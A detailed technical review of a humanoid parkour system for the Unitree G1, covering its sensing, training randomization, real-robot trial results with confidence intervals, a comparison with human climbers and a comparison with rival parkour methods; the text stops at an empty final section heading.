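Wu and colleagues' reason is that blur can obscure obstacles at high speed. A fast robot has to choose its manoeuvre from further away, where the obstacle fills less of the image. If the camera is a RealSense D435i, the model other G1 teams use, its nominal field of view is 87° by 58°, and each pixel would cover about one degree. From 1.2 m above the floor, it would see the top edges of the 58 and 76 cm blocks about five rows apart at 2 m, but only three at 3 m. A blur a few pixels wide could hide most of that difference.

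Other teams have kept the blur. *TACT-ful* (2026) blurs images of only 30 by 30 pixels to smooth the jagged edges that ray casting produces, and *SOLO* (2026) includes blur among the errors it simulates. Wu and colleagues do not report training a version of PHP with blur, so it is unclear how much leaving it out helped.

The opposite approach is to clean up the real depth images. *Perceptive Humanoid Motion from Simulation* (2026) replaces the RealSense's own depth measurements with those of a neural network, which runs on the G1's computer and produces much cleaner depth from the camera's two infrared images 30 times a second. The *Counterfactual Video Generation* team found that a similar network substantially narrowed the gap with simulation, but they ran theirs on an external computer connected by cable, which would be awkward for a robot that vaults.

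### Acting on an old picture

Each camera image is out of date by the time the robot acts on it, so Wu and colleagues trained the student policy in simulation with a random image delay of 60 to 80 milliseconds. The camera takes 30 images a second, so the policy also uses each image for up to 33 milliseconds before the next arrives. If the simulated delay doesn't already include that wait, an image can be as much as 113 milliseconds old before the next one replaces it.

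| Speed | Travel in 60 ms | Travel in 80 ms | Travel between pictures | Travel in 113 ms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 m/s | 6 cm | 8 cm | 3 cm | 11 cm |
| 2 m/s | 12 cm | 16 cm | 7 cm | 23 cm |
| 3 m/s | 18 cm | 24 cm | 10 cm | 34 cm |

A constant delay would be fairly easy to learn to correct for. With a delay of 70 milliseconds, a robot running at 3 m/s could treat every obstacle as 21 cm nearer than it looked. A varying delay is harder to correct for because the student isn't given the age of each image. The shortest and longest delays differ by 20 milliseconds, or 6 cm of travel at 3 m/s, so the student has to place the robot's hands in a way that tolerates that much error.

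The correction also depends on the robot's speed, which the student does not measure. Wu and colleagues suggest that the student can infer the robot's position and velocity from the camera. A single image can show how far away the wall is but not how fast the robot is approaching it, and the paper does not mention any stored images. The student probably infers the speed from the velocity command and the movement of the robot's joints.

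Most of the delay probably comes from the camera and the transfer of its images, not from the policy. In *CAP* (2026), another system that runs on a G1 with the same kind of camera, a policy-side update takes about 2 milliseconds.

### Varying the physics

Domain randomization also covers the body and the ground. The experts and the student trained with the same ranges:

| What varies | Range | What it guards against |
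|---|---|---|
| Static friction | 0.4 to 1.3 | Hands and feet slipping as they take weight |
| Sliding friction | 0.4 to 1.1 | A slip, once started, going further than expected |
| Bounce (restitution) | 0 to 0.5 | Hard or springy surfaces throwing the robot back |
| Neutral joint angles | ±0.01 radians, or ±0.03 at the ankles | Joints that are slightly out of calibration |
| Torso's centre of mass | ±2.5 cm forward or back, ±5 cm sideways and vertically | Batteries, cables and parts that the model puts in the wrong place |
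| Sudden changes in velocity | Up to 0.1 m/s horizontally, 0.05 m/s vertically and 0.1 radians/s in rotation | Knocks, and any other force the simulator gets wrong |

With a static friction of 0.4, a foot slips once the sideways force exceeds 40% of the force pressing it down. With a restitution of 0.5, a foot that hits the ground at 2 m/s rebounds at 1 m/s.

The pushes are gentle. Changing a 35 kg robot's velocity by 0.1 m/s takes a force of 35 newtons applied for a tenth of a second. The pushes seem to come every 1 to 3 seconds, although Wu and colleagues label that figure as the duration of a push. *SOLO* changes its robot's velocity by up to 1 m/s in each horizontal direction, every 10 to 15 seconds. Pushes that strong might be too much for PHP, since a robot knocked off course halfway through a vault has little chance of returning to its reference motion.

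Wu and colleagues do not report varying the robot's mass or joint stiffness, while *PRIOR* varies the mass of each body part by up to 20% and joint stiffness by up to 10%. If a real joint pushes slightly less hard than its model, a difference the student has not trained on, the robot could stall during a pull-up.

### Why the student practises every skill equally

Wu and colleagues switched off adaptive sampling for the student because it counts only failures, so it gives little practice to movements that succeed in simulation but shake on hardware. Suppose the student is learning twelve skills and fails at only two. If 10% of practice were shared equally and the rest went to the failures, each of the other ten skills would get less than 1%. Equal practice gives each about 8%, though it leaves less time for the hardest climbs. If one of those ten skills is a shaky step, the student has ten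 times as many chances to learn the expert's smoother version, and the penalty for abrupt changes in its actions applies ten times as often.

### How the robot selects a skill

Suppose, for example, that a robot is walking towards a 76 cm block under a command to go straight ahead at 1 m/s. The block appears as a patch of nearer pixels in the depth image, which the image network turns into 32 numbers. Proprioception adds 93 more: three for the direction of gravity, three for the pelvis's rotation speed, and 29 each for joint angles, joint speeds and the last action. The policy uses these numbers and the command to produce 29 joint targets, then repeats the process with new readings. Wu and colleagues do not state how often this happens, but *CAP* updates its policy 50 times a second and sends the latest targets to the joints 500 times a second.

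The student learned which skill to use from the labels in its training, since none of these numbers stands for "climb" or "vault". When it approached a 76 cm block at 1 m/s, the slow-climb expert supplied the correct actions, and at 2 m/s the fast-climb expert did. The student learned to produce different actions for those two sets of inputs.

The policy also settles on a manoeuvre gradually. Far from the block, the experts are all walking or running, so their actions at a given speed are much the same whatever comes next. They diverge over the last few steps, when the block fills more of the camera's view. Once its hands are on the ledge, the robot is in a pose that occurs only in climbs, which helps keep the policy on that manoeuvre even if the camera can no longer see the edge.

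Selection should be least reliable between the heights the student practised. Block heights varied randomly by up to 5 cm, so the student practised on blocks of 53 to 63 cm and 71 to 81 cm. A 67 cm block falls between these ranges. The student might adapt one climb to it, or it might blend the two into a motion that doesn't work as either. Wu and colleagues do not report tests at such heights.

### What the velocity command contains

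Wu and colleagues call the command a "discrete 2D velocity command". When they generate the training runs, they build it as a two-component vector from one of two speeds and one of five directions. They say that the student receives these commands but don't specify in what form.

The student could receive the velocity command as a vector, so that 2 m/s at 45° to the left would be 1.41 m/s forward and 1.41 m/s to the left. Or it could receive a one-hot code, a row of zeros with a single 1 marking the chosen option. Chen and colleagues state that PHP uses a one-hot command, but they don't give their evidence. The word "discrete" is consistent with their account but doesn't confirm it, since a vector limited to ten values is also discrete.

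An operator could command 1.5 m/s with a vector, even if the policy has never practised with that command, but not with a one-hot code for two speeds. Neither version explains how the operator asks for the cat vault, which uses a third speed, 3 m/s, or what triggers the policy to stand still.

### Trying the policy in a browser

The demonstration on Amazon FAR's project page runs the policy in the reader's browser using MuJoCo, a physics simulator. Wu and colleagues ran their velocity-tracking comparison in IsaacLab and probably trained PHP there too. Simulators calculate contact differently, and a policy can come to depend on the quirks of the one it was trained in. If PHP was trained in IsaacLab, its ability to climb in MuJoCo shows that it doesn't depend entirely on IsaacLab's quirks.

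A reader can check several claims on the page. Approaching the same block at low and high speed should produce different manoeuvres. Turning at the last moment, or running at a block near its corner, tests how well the policy handles a poor approach. Letting go of the forward key halfway up, despite the instructions on the page, tests a situation absent from training, where the command never changed during a manoeuvre. The page has a reset for when the robot fails or drifts off course.

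The simulated demonstration cannot show how well the policy works with a real camera, hot motors or a slippery box. Amazon FAR does not say whether the simulated images include noise and delay, or whether the demonstration uses the same version of the policy that ran on the robot. A user also cannot reliably estimate the success rate from a few minutes of play.

### Code and weights

The project page does not offer the training code or the policy's weights (the numbers that make up the trained network). The demonstration runs entirely in the browser, so the reader's computer must download some form of the policy, but it comes without instructions for using it on a robot. On 3 April 2026, none of the ten public repositories listed on Amazon FAR's GitHub page was named after PHP.

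The most useful of the ten is Holosoma, which Amazon FAR has released under a licence that allows reuse. It includes scripts for retargeting human movement and training a G1 to follow it, which covers much of the first and third steps of PHP's pipeline. Sferrazza, one of PHP's leaders, lists Holosoma among the tools and PHP among the results in the lecture abstract *Humanoid Robot Learning*, but does not say whether the team used Holosoma to build PHP. Anyone rebuilding PHP from these public parts would probably still have to write the motion matching, the simulated camera and the combined training, and find their own recordings of people climbing walls.

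## Testing the robot on real obstacles

The student policy ran on the real G1 just as it came out of simulation. Wu and colleagues counted its successes at five tasks and noted how it failed. It succeeded in 37 of 46 attempts:

| Task | Successes | 95% interval | Toppled over | Wrist gave way |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Step, 36 cm | 9 of 10 | 60–98% | 1 | 0 |
| Climb, 58 cm | 10 of 10 | 72–100% | 0 | 0 |
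| Climb, 76 cm | 8 of 10 | 49–94% | 2 | 0 |
| Climb, 125 cm | 4 of 8 | 22–78% | 1 | 3 |
| Cat vault | 6 of 8 | 41–93% | 1 | 1 |

The list leaves out the 94 cm climb, the dash vault and the speed vault. Both vaults appear in the team's videos, but Wu and colleagues report no hardware result for the 94 cm climb. They also do not define success on hardware, so it is unclear whether a successful climb included getting down from the wall.

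### What eight or ten trials can show

Wu and colleagues give only the counts. The intervals come from Wilson's formula, which *LLMs as MDP Designers* (2026) applies to its own sets of ten trials. Each interval is the range of true success rates that fit the count reasonably well:

(p + z²/2n ± z × √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

Here p is the share of trials that succeeded, n is the number of trials, and z is 1.96 for a 95% interval. For the 1.25 m wall, p is 0.5 and n is 8, which gives (0.740 ± 0.422) / 1.480, or 22% to 78%. Eight trials are too few to tell whether the robot would get up the wall one time in four or three times in four.

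The simpler textbook formula, p ± z × √(p(1 − p)/n), gives a misleading result for the 58 cm climb. Because the robot succeeded in all ten attempts, the formula gives an interval from 100% to 100%, which implies that the robot never fails. But a robot that fails one climb in five would still succeed ten times in a row in about 11% of such tests.

The results suggest that the robot is less reliable on the 1.25 m wall, where it failed four times, than on the 58 cm block, where it never failed. If it were equally good at both, all four failures would happen on the wall only about 2% of the time. The difference between 8 of 10 successes on the 76 cm block and 10 of 10 on the 58 cm block could easily be chance.

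The counts also don't show a clear loss of performance between simulation and reality on the lower blocks. If the robot's real success rate on the 76 cm block equaled its simulated rate of 95%, it would still succeed in eight or fewer out of ten attempts about 9% of the time. There is no simulation score for the 1.25 m wall, so those eight attempts are the only published measure of how reliably the robot climbs it.

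Small tests are common in robotics. According to *Beyond Binary Success* (2026), practical constraints often limit tests of robots that handle objects to between 10 and 60 trials. *RoboLab* (2026), a simulation benchmark, recommends at least 100 trials for conclusions about a single task, which narrows the confidence interval to about 10 percentage points either side of a 50% score. That many trials are easy to run in simulation. On the real wall, the team rested the robot for ten minutes after every five climbs, so 100 attempts would require more than three hours of cooling alone. Wu and colleagues attribute the small number of trials to hardware constraints and do not present the results as a statistically significant benchmark.

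The uncertainty is probably larger than the intervals show, because Wilson's formula assumes that the trials are independent. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey, warns that robot trials may be correlated when they share a setup or an operator, or when the robot runs continuously. The wall climbs are probably correlated, since the motors get hotter between rests and the fifth climb in a batch therefore takes place under slightly different conditions from the first.

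In *Robot Learning as an Empirical Science*, Kress-Gazit, Hashimoto and colleagues (2024) ask researchers to publish the experimental conditions, a statistical analysis and a description of failures alongside the success rate. The PHP paper describes the failures in its trials but gives few of the conditions. The missing details include the starting distance, the angle of approach and the robot's speed on the three lower blocks. Without that speed, readers can't tell which skill the robot was using there.

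### Toppling off the side

Five of the nine failures happened because the robot approached too close to one side of the obstacle and toppled over. It did this at least once in every task except the 58 cm climb.

The training data may explain this. The team varied the width, angle and other dimensions of each box but does not mention shifting the boxes sideways. If the software always centred the box on the recorded movement, the robot would have come close to an end only when the box was narrow or the robot had drifted. Wu and colleagues suggest adding more approaches near the edges so that the policy can learn to recover from them.

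The operator, who lines the robot up, may be partly responsible. A small error in direction also takes the robot further off line as it crosses. On a block 1 m deep, a robot heading 20° off straight ends up 36 cm to one side.

### Wrists that give way

In the other four failures, a wrist could not support the robot's body or withstand the impact of the climb. Three happened on the 1.25 m wall and one in the cat vault, which also puts a heavy load on the hands. If the wrists had held and nothing else had gone wrong, the robot would have climbed the wall in seven of eight attempts.

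Wu and colleagues attribute these failures to the limits of the hardware, but in their table they label them "bad wrist pose", which sounds more like a fault in control. The two explanations are compatible, because the load on a wrist depends on its pose, and a stronger wrist can tolerate a worse pose. Suppose half the weight of the 35 kg robot rests on one hand. If the force passes 5 cm to one side of the wrist joint, the motor has to resist about 9 newton-metres of torque. At 10 cm the torque doubles, and if the force passes straight through the joint, there is almost none.

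The proposed remedies address both explanations. One is a better wrist, and the other is a training objective that discourages the policy from driving motors to their torque limits during hard impacts, because a motor already at its limit can't supply extra torque if the hand lands badly.

### Failures left out of the count

The success rates exclude failures from overheating and from overcurrent protection, a safety feature that responds when a motor draws too much current. These failures happened roughly once every five wall climbs, so the team introduced the ten-minute rests.

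Including these attempts would lower the success rate on the high wall. If one attempt in five ended this way, the eight counted attempts came from a total of ten, and the robot got up the wall in 4 of 10 instead of 4 of 8. This is a rough estimate, because Wu and colleagues do not give the exact number or say whether the failures continued once the rests began.

The researchers call these failures hardware-specific and unrelated to their framework, but the policy seems to contribute to them. It determines how much torque the motors produce, and nothing in its training rewarded it for climbing with less. A motor's torque is roughly proportional to its current, and the heat in its windings to the square of the current, so 20% more torque produces about 44% more heat. Another policy might get the same robot up the wall with cooler motors.

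Heat is a problem for other humanoids too. In *Autonomous Track Racing with a Commercially Available Humanoid* (2026), over-temperature protection stopped the motors after about 50 m of running, and the robot fell.

Leaving out these failures makes sense when judging whether the policy has learned to climb, but an estimate of how often the robot will get up a wall should include them.

### Vaulting and dropping at speed

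In the cat vault where the robot reached 3.41 m/s, the obstacle was 0.5 m long. The robot travelled more than 2 m in the 0.8 seconds between its toes leaving the ground and touching down again. It therefore kept moving quickly while its hands were on the obstacle.

These figures come from a successful vault, but the robot failed in two of the eight counted attempts. Perceptive Humanoid Parkour gives no success rate for the cat vault followed by a dash vault, one of the most striking demonstrations.

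Wu and colleagues say the camera is a limit at these speeds. It has a short range and a narrow field of view, so a fast robot may have to commit to a manoeuvre before it can see the obstacle's shape properly. The trials do not show how often this caused a failure, since both cat vault failures were classed as toppling or a bad wrist pose.

The robot also dropped from the 1.25 m wall and bent its legs to absorb the landing. A body in free fall from that height lands after half a second at nearly 5 m/s. In other videos on Amazon FAR's project page, the robot rolls down from the wall. Neither method has a reported success rate.

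### Longer courses

Two longer runs tested whether the robot could handle one obstacle after another. In a 48-second run, it stepped over low obstacles and climbed low and high ones while people moved several of them by about half a metre. A 60-second run apparently included blocks of 36, 58 and 76 cm.

The robot has to place its hands within a few centimetres, so half a metre is a large shift. At 2 m/s, it changes when the robot arrives by a quarter of a second. A robot following a fixed sequence of movements would miss the obstacle, so the 48-second run is good evidence that PHP uses its camera to time its manoeuvres.

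The test with moved obstacles is weaker evidence of quick reactions. The policy keeps no map that would become outdated when a block moves, and it trained with many different approach distances. If a block moves while the robot is still several steps away, the robot faces an approach similar to those it trained on. A block that moved during the last step or two would be much harder to handle. Wu and colleagues do not report how far away the robot was when each obstacle moved.

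They also give no success rate for either course and do not say how many attempts they made. The single-obstacle results allow a rough estimate. For a course with one obstacle of each height, if each success is independent of the others, the chance of completing it is

0.9 × 1.0 × 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.36

The robot would finish about one run in three, or 72% of runs if the 1.25 m wall were removed. The length of the course matters as well as the height of the obstacles, since a robot that clears each obstacle 90% of the time would complete a ten-obstacle course only 35% of the time.

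The estimate is very uncertain because each rate comes from ten trials or fewer. It would be 5% if every rate were at the bottom of its 95% interval and 72% if every rate were at the top. Both extremes are unlikely, but with a range this wide, the single-obstacle trials are weak evidence of how the robot would do on a course.

Success on one obstacle is probably not independent of success on the others, either. Motors warm up during a run, and a clumsy landing can spoil the approach to the next obstacle, which would make long courses harder than multiplying the success rates implies. But if many failures in the single-obstacle trials came from poor alignment, an operator who steers well could do better over a whole course. A video of one complete run is still compatible with a success rate of 36%, since at that rate a team would need about three attempts on average to film one.

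### Comparing the robot with people

Wu and colleagues present the wall climb under the heading "Human-Level Agility". They tested that claim with what they call an informal, small-scale comparison, in which four adults climbed two walls. These walls were higher than the robot's because the adults were taller than the robot.

| | Mid wall | High wall |
|---|---|---|
| Robot's wall | 76 cm | 125 cm |
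| Adults' wall | 105 cm | 160 cm |
| Robot's wall as a share of the adults' | 72% | 78% |
| Robot's time | 1.94 s | 2.63 s |
| Adults' time | 1.89 s | 3.51 s |
| Adults who got up | 4 of 4 | 3 of 4 |

The robot was 3% slower than the adults on the mid wall and 25% faster on the high one. Wu and colleagues say they set the robot's walls at about 70% of the height of the adults' so that the walls would be equally high relative to their bodies. The mid wall roughly fits that ratio, but for the high wall to fit, the adults' wall would have had to be 179 cm high, and it was 160 cm.

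No single body height makes both of the adults' walls proportional to the robot's. The robot is 1.3 m tall, so its mid wall is 58% of its height and its high wall is 96%. The adults' mid wall would be 58% of the height of someone 1.80 m tall, but their high wall would be 96% of the height of someone 1.66 m tall. Wu and colleagues do not give the participants' heights. If the participants averaged 1.80 m, their high wall was only 89% of their height, so they were slower than the robot on an easier wall. If they averaged 1.66 m, the high walls matched, but the mid wall was harder for them than for the robot, and they were still slightly faster on it.

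Matching the walls doesn't make the times directly comparable, either, because shorter bodies swing faster. As with a pendulum, the time a swing takes is proportional to the square root of the length. Using the ratios in the table, a human-sized robot that moved in the same way would take about 2.3 seconds on the mid wall, about 21% slower than the adults, and about 3.0 seconds on the high wall, about 15% faster. This correction is crude, but it makes the mid-wall times look less like a tie.

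The result on the high wall probably depends mostly on technique. The robot used a fast wall hop learned from a recording. The four adults were untrained, and Wu and colleagues explain that untrained people generally can't do this move and have to climb more slowly. *Analysis of Fluency of Movement in Parkour* also found that advanced parkour athletes and beginners differ in how long they take over the same movements, so the four adults set a low standard for parkour.

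In their one comparison with someone who knows the technique, Wu and colleagues describe the robot's climbing pace as comparable to that in a YouTube parkour tutorial. But a person giving a lesson has no reason to hurry, and the paper does not give the height of the wall in the video.

Speed is also only part of agility. The times don't reflect the robot's failures, and it failed half of its counted attempts at the high wall. It seems fair to say that when the robot succeeds, it climbs a wall about as fast as an untrained adult, and perhaps faster if the wall is high.

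### Changes between versions of the paper

The February 2026 version of the paper omits the number of hardware trials, the types of failure, the excluded failures and the comparison with four adults, all of which appear in the conference paper published in July. The tutorial is the February version's only comparison with a person. Journalists who covered the work in March could therefore read about the 1.25 m wall in the paper, but not how often the robot failed to climb it. Amazon FAR's project page shows videos of the robot but gives no success rates.

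The reported time for the high wall also changed. In February, Wu and colleagues wrote that the robot climbed onto it in 3.63 seconds, measured from the moment its toes left the ground. The same sentence in the conference paper gives 2.67 seconds. The table comparing the robot with the adults lists 2.63 seconds. This 0.04-second difference is about one frame of ordinary video and could come from the timing or from a separate climb.

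Wu and colleagues do not explain why the time fell by almost a second. The main simulation scores are identical in both versions, so there is no sign that they retrained the student. They may have filmed a faster climb, or stopped timing at a different point in the movement.

The change affects the comparison with people. The adults took 3.51 seconds, so the robot is faster at 2.63 seconds but would have been slightly slower at 3.63. Publishing the times of all four successful climbs would show which figure is typical.

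## Choosing between this method and its alternatives

PHP uses human recordings only in training. Some humanoid parkour systems that other teams published in 2026 still have the robot follow a movement after training, others reward it for moving in a humanlike style, and at least one uses no human movement at all.

### Following a movement while the robot runs

Deep Whole-body Parkour, from January, adds a camera to motion tracking. Its policy receives a depth image and the next second of a reference motion, as ten poses 0.1 seconds apart. An operator walks a G1 to a rough starting point and triggers one of four movements, including a kneeling climb, a rolling vault and a dive roll. The camera helps the robot correct its approach, but the operator chooses the movement.

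Zhuang and colleagues recorded expert performers with motion capture and scanned the obstacles with an iPad. In training, the robot started within 15 cm of the recorded starting point in each direction. In simulation, it still succeeded from almost everywhere in a square 1.2 m across except near the boundary. The real robot performed the movements indoors and outdoors, on obstacles including a box 0.4 m high, but the paper gives no trial counts.

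*Learning Whole-Body Humanoid Locomotion via Motion Generation and Motion Tracking* (April 2026) replaces the recording with a diffusion model, a network that gradually removes random noise to create a movement suited to the terrain ahead. A second network then tracks that movement. Chen and colleagues object that running both networks is slow and requires an extra computer, and that the movements are stiff because there is little training data. Wu and colleagues also argue that such generators get much worse when recordings are scarce. But Chen and colleagues are describing a competitor, and in their own comparison the competitor scores 98.7% on stairs with 35 cm steps, compared with 83.4% for their system.

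### Letting rewards shape the movement

APEX teaches humanoids to cross high platforms without using human motion data. *Terrain-Indexed Motion Priors and Geometric Support for Extreme Humanoid Parkour* (Sun, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) describes it as learning each skill from a reward for progress, then distilling the skills into one policy.

At the conference where PHP appeared, Wang and colleagues presented a G1 that walks, jumps and climbs among boxes. It needs no reference motion once deployed, but training for each skill starts from a video of a person. During training, the policy switches between two tasks. In one, it earns reward for matching the video. In the other, it starts from a random position and earns reward mainly for reaching a random goal. The policy's inputs are the same in both tasks, so it can use what it learned by imitation to reach new goals.

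In simulation, Wang and colleagues shifted the robot's starting point by up to 2 m forwards or backwards and 1 m sideways, and turned the robot by up to 45°. Their policy got it onto the box in 76% of trials, compared with 57% for a policy that tracked a reference motion and 53% for one trained by reward alone. Under the tracking policy, the robot sometimes tried to jump backwards to realign with the reference.

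Wang and colleagues' policy trained by reward alone climbed the box every time from the usual starting point. Wu and colleagues found that a robot trained without human movement never got over a 58 cm block, but they used a standard reward for following a speed command. Wang and colleagues designed their reward carefully for the task. So human movement may not be essential for climbing, although the reward-only robot moved aggressively and often finished in about 2 seconds a climb that took 10 in the reference motion.

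Wang and colleagues use motion-capture cameras to track their real robot's position and a simple program to set its goals from the known layout of the boxes. The robot does not see the boxes itself. They also tried giving one policy several skills and a map of the terrain, but published only example movements from it.

Other systems use AMP, the style reward that Wu and colleagues tried without much success. Wu and colleagues list *Hiking in the Wild* (January 2026) among the work whose real robots have shown only less agile skills, such as walking and stepping. *Now You See That* (Sun, Su and colleagues, 2026) trained separate style networks for stairs and platforms, for gaps, and for rough ground. It also simulated both images of a stereo camera, so that holes appeared in the simulated depth wherever the two images did not match. Its full-sized robot succeeded in 88 of 90 real trials on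 stairs, 40 cm platforms and gaps of more than 45 cm, and both failures happened while it was going down stairs.

### Growing a skill from one video

Light-Loco-Parkour, from August, starts with a policy that can already walk. Chen and colleagues used rewards to train this policy to follow speed commands over stairs, narrow planks and stepping stones. They then added a climb, a speed vault and a reverse vault, in which the robot crosses a box back first.

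Each skill starts from one video clip. Once a simulated robot can imitate the clip, the software takes the best of several runs, raises both the recorded motion and the obstacle by 5 to 10 cm, and uses the result as the next reference. Repeating this raised the climb from 45 cm to 75 cm. A policy given exact ground heights and only a single reference climbed 60 cm, but training failed at 65 cm and above. PHP, by contrast, has a separate library entry for each climbing height.

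The two systems also teach transitions differently. Wu and colleagues build run-ups into the data before training, while Chen and colleagues train the transitions after the robot has learned the skills. Chen's team puts the robot in scenes that mix walking terrain with obstacles and rewards it for following the command and reaching a point beyond the obstacle. Some attempts start on the far side, so the robot soon reaches the reward there during training. An AMP reward encourages walking until the robot reaches a trigger position, then encourages the skill.

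With this stage, the robot switched to the right behaviour and completed it in 98% of 100 simulated trials, compared with 33% without the stage and 51% without the AMP reward. The finished policy receives no command specifying which skill to use, but the designers still use the trigger position to decide where a skill should begin during training.

The team's 90 cm robot, Lightbot 0, weighs 18.9 kg. It reached 3.14 m/s in a speed vault, crossed planks and stepping stones, and climbed outdoor stairs. It also climbed a 50 cm obstacle with sloping sides, a shape absent from its training. This is a wider range of terrain than PHP has shown, but Chen and colleagues do not report how often the real robot failed. They say it performs less well when obstacles overlap or follow one another closely, a situation also missing from PHP's training data.

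### Do the criticisms of PHP hold up?

Chen and colleagues write that PHP's robot seems to be pulled towards any obstacle ahead of it. The training data make this plausible. In every run, the robot performs one manoeuvre and crosses the obstacle in its path. Wu and colleagues describe no run in which it stops or turns away, and none of the five directions is backwards. The distractor boxes should teach the policy to ignore objects beside its route, so "any obstacle" is probably too strong, but they don't teach it to stop at or turn away from a box straight ahead. PHP's simulation tests would not reveal the problem, because the command is always to go forward and the robot succeeds by crossing the obstacle.

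Chen and colleagues' explanation is less convincing. They blame reference motions synthesised by hand, but PHP uses software to join the clips, and people do only some of the preparation. Missing examples are a more likely cause. Motion matching could supply them with little extra work, for instance by placing a box in front of a robot that is about to turn.

Chen and colleagues commanded their own robot to back away from an obstacle, and it did. They did not test PHP, which has no command for walking backwards. A fairer test would be to command a robot to stop or turn in front of a block, which anyone can try with PHP in its browser demonstration.

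They also write that PHP cannot follow a commanded speed accurately because it uses a one-hot command, which has one switch per option. Wu and colleagues do not confirm that PHP uses one. Even if it does, the command would limit which speeds the operator can request, not how closely the robot keeps to them.

PHP's reward suggests poor speed control, because it scores the robot on matching a reference motion and has no term that compares the robot's speed with the command. Light-Loco-Parkour rewards the robot directly for matching the commanded speed and turning rate, so it may well follow commands better. Neither team has published its robot's speed error.

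Chen and colleagues also wrongly say that PHP mainly crosses obstacles at about 0.45 and 0.60 of the robot's height and has not shown the greater relative heights they tested. PHP's abstract mentions its climb of the 1.25 m wall, which is 0.96 of the robot's height. In simulation, PHP also climbed a 94 cm block, a relative height of 0.72, in every trial at 1 m/s. Light-Loco-Parkour had a success rate of 98.8% at the same relative height and 33.4% at 0.83, the highest tested.

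Chen and colleagues appear to have copied PHP's scores from its paper and matched them to their own tests by relative height. They therefore compare PHP's score for climbing a 58 cm block with their own robot's score for vaulting a 40 cm box.

### What happens without memory

Light-Loco-Parkour's policy includes a GRU (gated recurrent unit), which carries information from one time step to the next. When Chen and colleagues trained a version without it, the success rate fell from 99.2% to 54.0% on the 60 cm climb, from 99.0% to 23.4% on the speed vault over a 40 cm box, and from 99.9% to zero on stepping stones.

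Memory lets the policy estimate how fast the body is moving, which no sensor on the robot measures directly, and retain information about terrain that has left the camera's view. This helps on stepping stones, where the camera has a limited view of where the feet must land.

PHP's student has no memory of earlier images, yet it climbed the 58 and 76 cm blocks in at least 90% of simulated trials, so the 54% figure does not predict PHP's performance. PHP practised mostly at two speeds, so the command roughly indicates the robot's speed. It also trained for 20,000 iterations, compared with 15,000 for each version of Light-Loco-Parkour.

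The test may also exaggerate the effect of memory, because removing the GRU probably removed a training task too. In that task, a small extra network reconstructs the exact ground heights from the GRU's contents, which forces the policy to store information about the terrain.

The policy in Terrain-Indexed Motion Priors uses a single depth image and the last five frames of proprioception, from which a separate network estimates the body's velocity. The real robot crossed an obstacle about 1 m high in all ten trials, so a short record of the body's own movement may be enough for climbing.

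Memory would probably help PHP most in situations its simulation tests leave out, such as speeds between 1 and 2 m/s or obstacles close together. It might also help on top of a block, where the sides can be out of view. Most of PHP's counted hardware failures were falls off the side, though poor alignment could also explain them. Adding a GRU and repeating the simulation tests would be a fairly simple way to check whether memory helps.

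Memory also has limits. On the 75 cm climb, Light-Loco-Parkour's policy, which uses a GRU for memory, succeeded in 33.4% of trials, while the teacher, which had exact ground heights, succeeded in 98.6%. Chen and colleagues attribute this to the camera's movement, which makes the obstacle's height hard to judge during the approach.

### Matching the style to the terrain

Sun and colleagues published Terrain-Indexed Motion Priors after Light-Loco-Parkour and cite that paper. Their robot, the Noetix E1, has 23 joints and learned from about 77 seconds of clips, only 10 seconds of which show obstacles. They used a simulated robot to turn the clips into references, as Chen and colleagues did.

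The policy then learns with AMP, but the network that scores style has four outputs, for flat ground and for low, middle and high obstacles. In front of a high obstacle, the robot earns the style reward for standing, walking or climbing as in the high-obstacle clip, not the low-obstacle one. With one style for all terrain, the policy crossed the low obstacle in every trial, the middle one in 66% of trials and the high one in none. Wu and colleagues' AMP robot also did worst on the harder obstacles, perhaps for the same reason.

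In the last stage, the software looks for flat areas that are large enough for a hand or knee, away from edges and within reach. The robot is rewarded for moving its hands and knees towards these areas and for putting weight on them. The weight of the style reward gradually falls by half, so the robot can place its hands differently from the person in the clip.

This stage made the most difference on a platform 1 m high with a top only 1 m square, where it raised success from 51% to 93%. Success was 46% with only a weaker style reward and 59% with only a reward for good support. PHP has no reward for choosing a safe place to put a hand. Adding one might reduce its two main hardware failures, toppling off the side and wrists giving way.

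On the real E1, the policy crossed the low and high obstacles in all ten trials of each. It crossed the middle obstacle in nine of ten trials and lost its arm support in the other. It completed four of five courses containing all three obstacles. In the failed run, the robot turned abruptly and tried to cross the low obstacle with a cartwheel-like movement normally used on the middle one. The policy also succeeded in 13 of 15 trials with obstacle heights 1 to 3 cm outside its training range.

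By Wilson's formula, 29 successes in 30 trials are consistent with a true success rate of 83% to 99%, and 4 successes in 5 trials with a rate of 38% to 96%. PHP succeeded in 27 of 30 trials on its three lower blocks, so chance could easily explain the difference.

Sun and colleagues also built a version of PHP's method and tested it in simulation. It crossed the low, middle and high obstacles in 100%, 99% and 95% of trials, but completed only 80% of courses with all three, compared with 96% for their own policy. Multiplying the single-obstacle success rates gives an expected 94%, so the PHP-style policy lost about 14 percentage points when it had to cross the obstacles in sequence. But their description of this version does not mention motion matching, the part of PHP that teaches transitions, so the result is weak evidence about PHP itself.

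### The systems side by side

Each height below is the greatest that the paper clearly states for an obstacle its real robot crossed. The exception is Wang and colleagues' box, whose height comes from their description of the climbing-down task. The ratios use a height of 1.3 m for the G1.

| System | Obstacle height | Share of robot's height | Human movement needed | Obstacle sensing | Real trials |
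|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PHP | 125 cm | 0.96 | 66 s of parkour, 8 min of standing, walking and running | Depth camera | 37 of 46 |
| Light-Loco-Parkour | 50 cm | 0.56 | One video per skill | Depth camera | No counts |
| Terrain-Indexed Motion Priors | About 100 cm | Robot's height not given | 77 s, including 10 s on obstacles | Depth camera | 29 of 30 single obstacles, 4 of 5 courses |
| Deep Whole-body Parkour | 40 cm | 0.31 | Motion capture of four movements | Depth camera; operator picks the movement | No counts |
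| Wang and colleagues | About 50 cm | 0.38 | One video per skill | Motion-capture cameras in the room | No counts |
| Now You See That | 40 cm | Robot's height not given | Separate recordings for each terrain type | Stereo depth camera | 88 of 90 |

The table is a poor basis for ranking the methods because relative height ignores strength and weight. Chen and colleagues point out that Lightbot's motors are much weaker than those of 1.3 m robots, but its mass times its height is only 37% of the G1's, so its joints also need much less torque to hold the same pose.

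The tasks also differ. A robot can step onto a 40 cm platform but needs its arms for a 1 m obstacle. The E1's obstacles were frames with open centres, which offer less support than PHP's solid blocks. To count a trial as a success, Sun and colleagues also required a stable landing without help, whereas Wu and colleagues do not define success for their hardware tests. None of these papers compares two of the systems on the same real robot and obstacles.

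### Which method suits which aim

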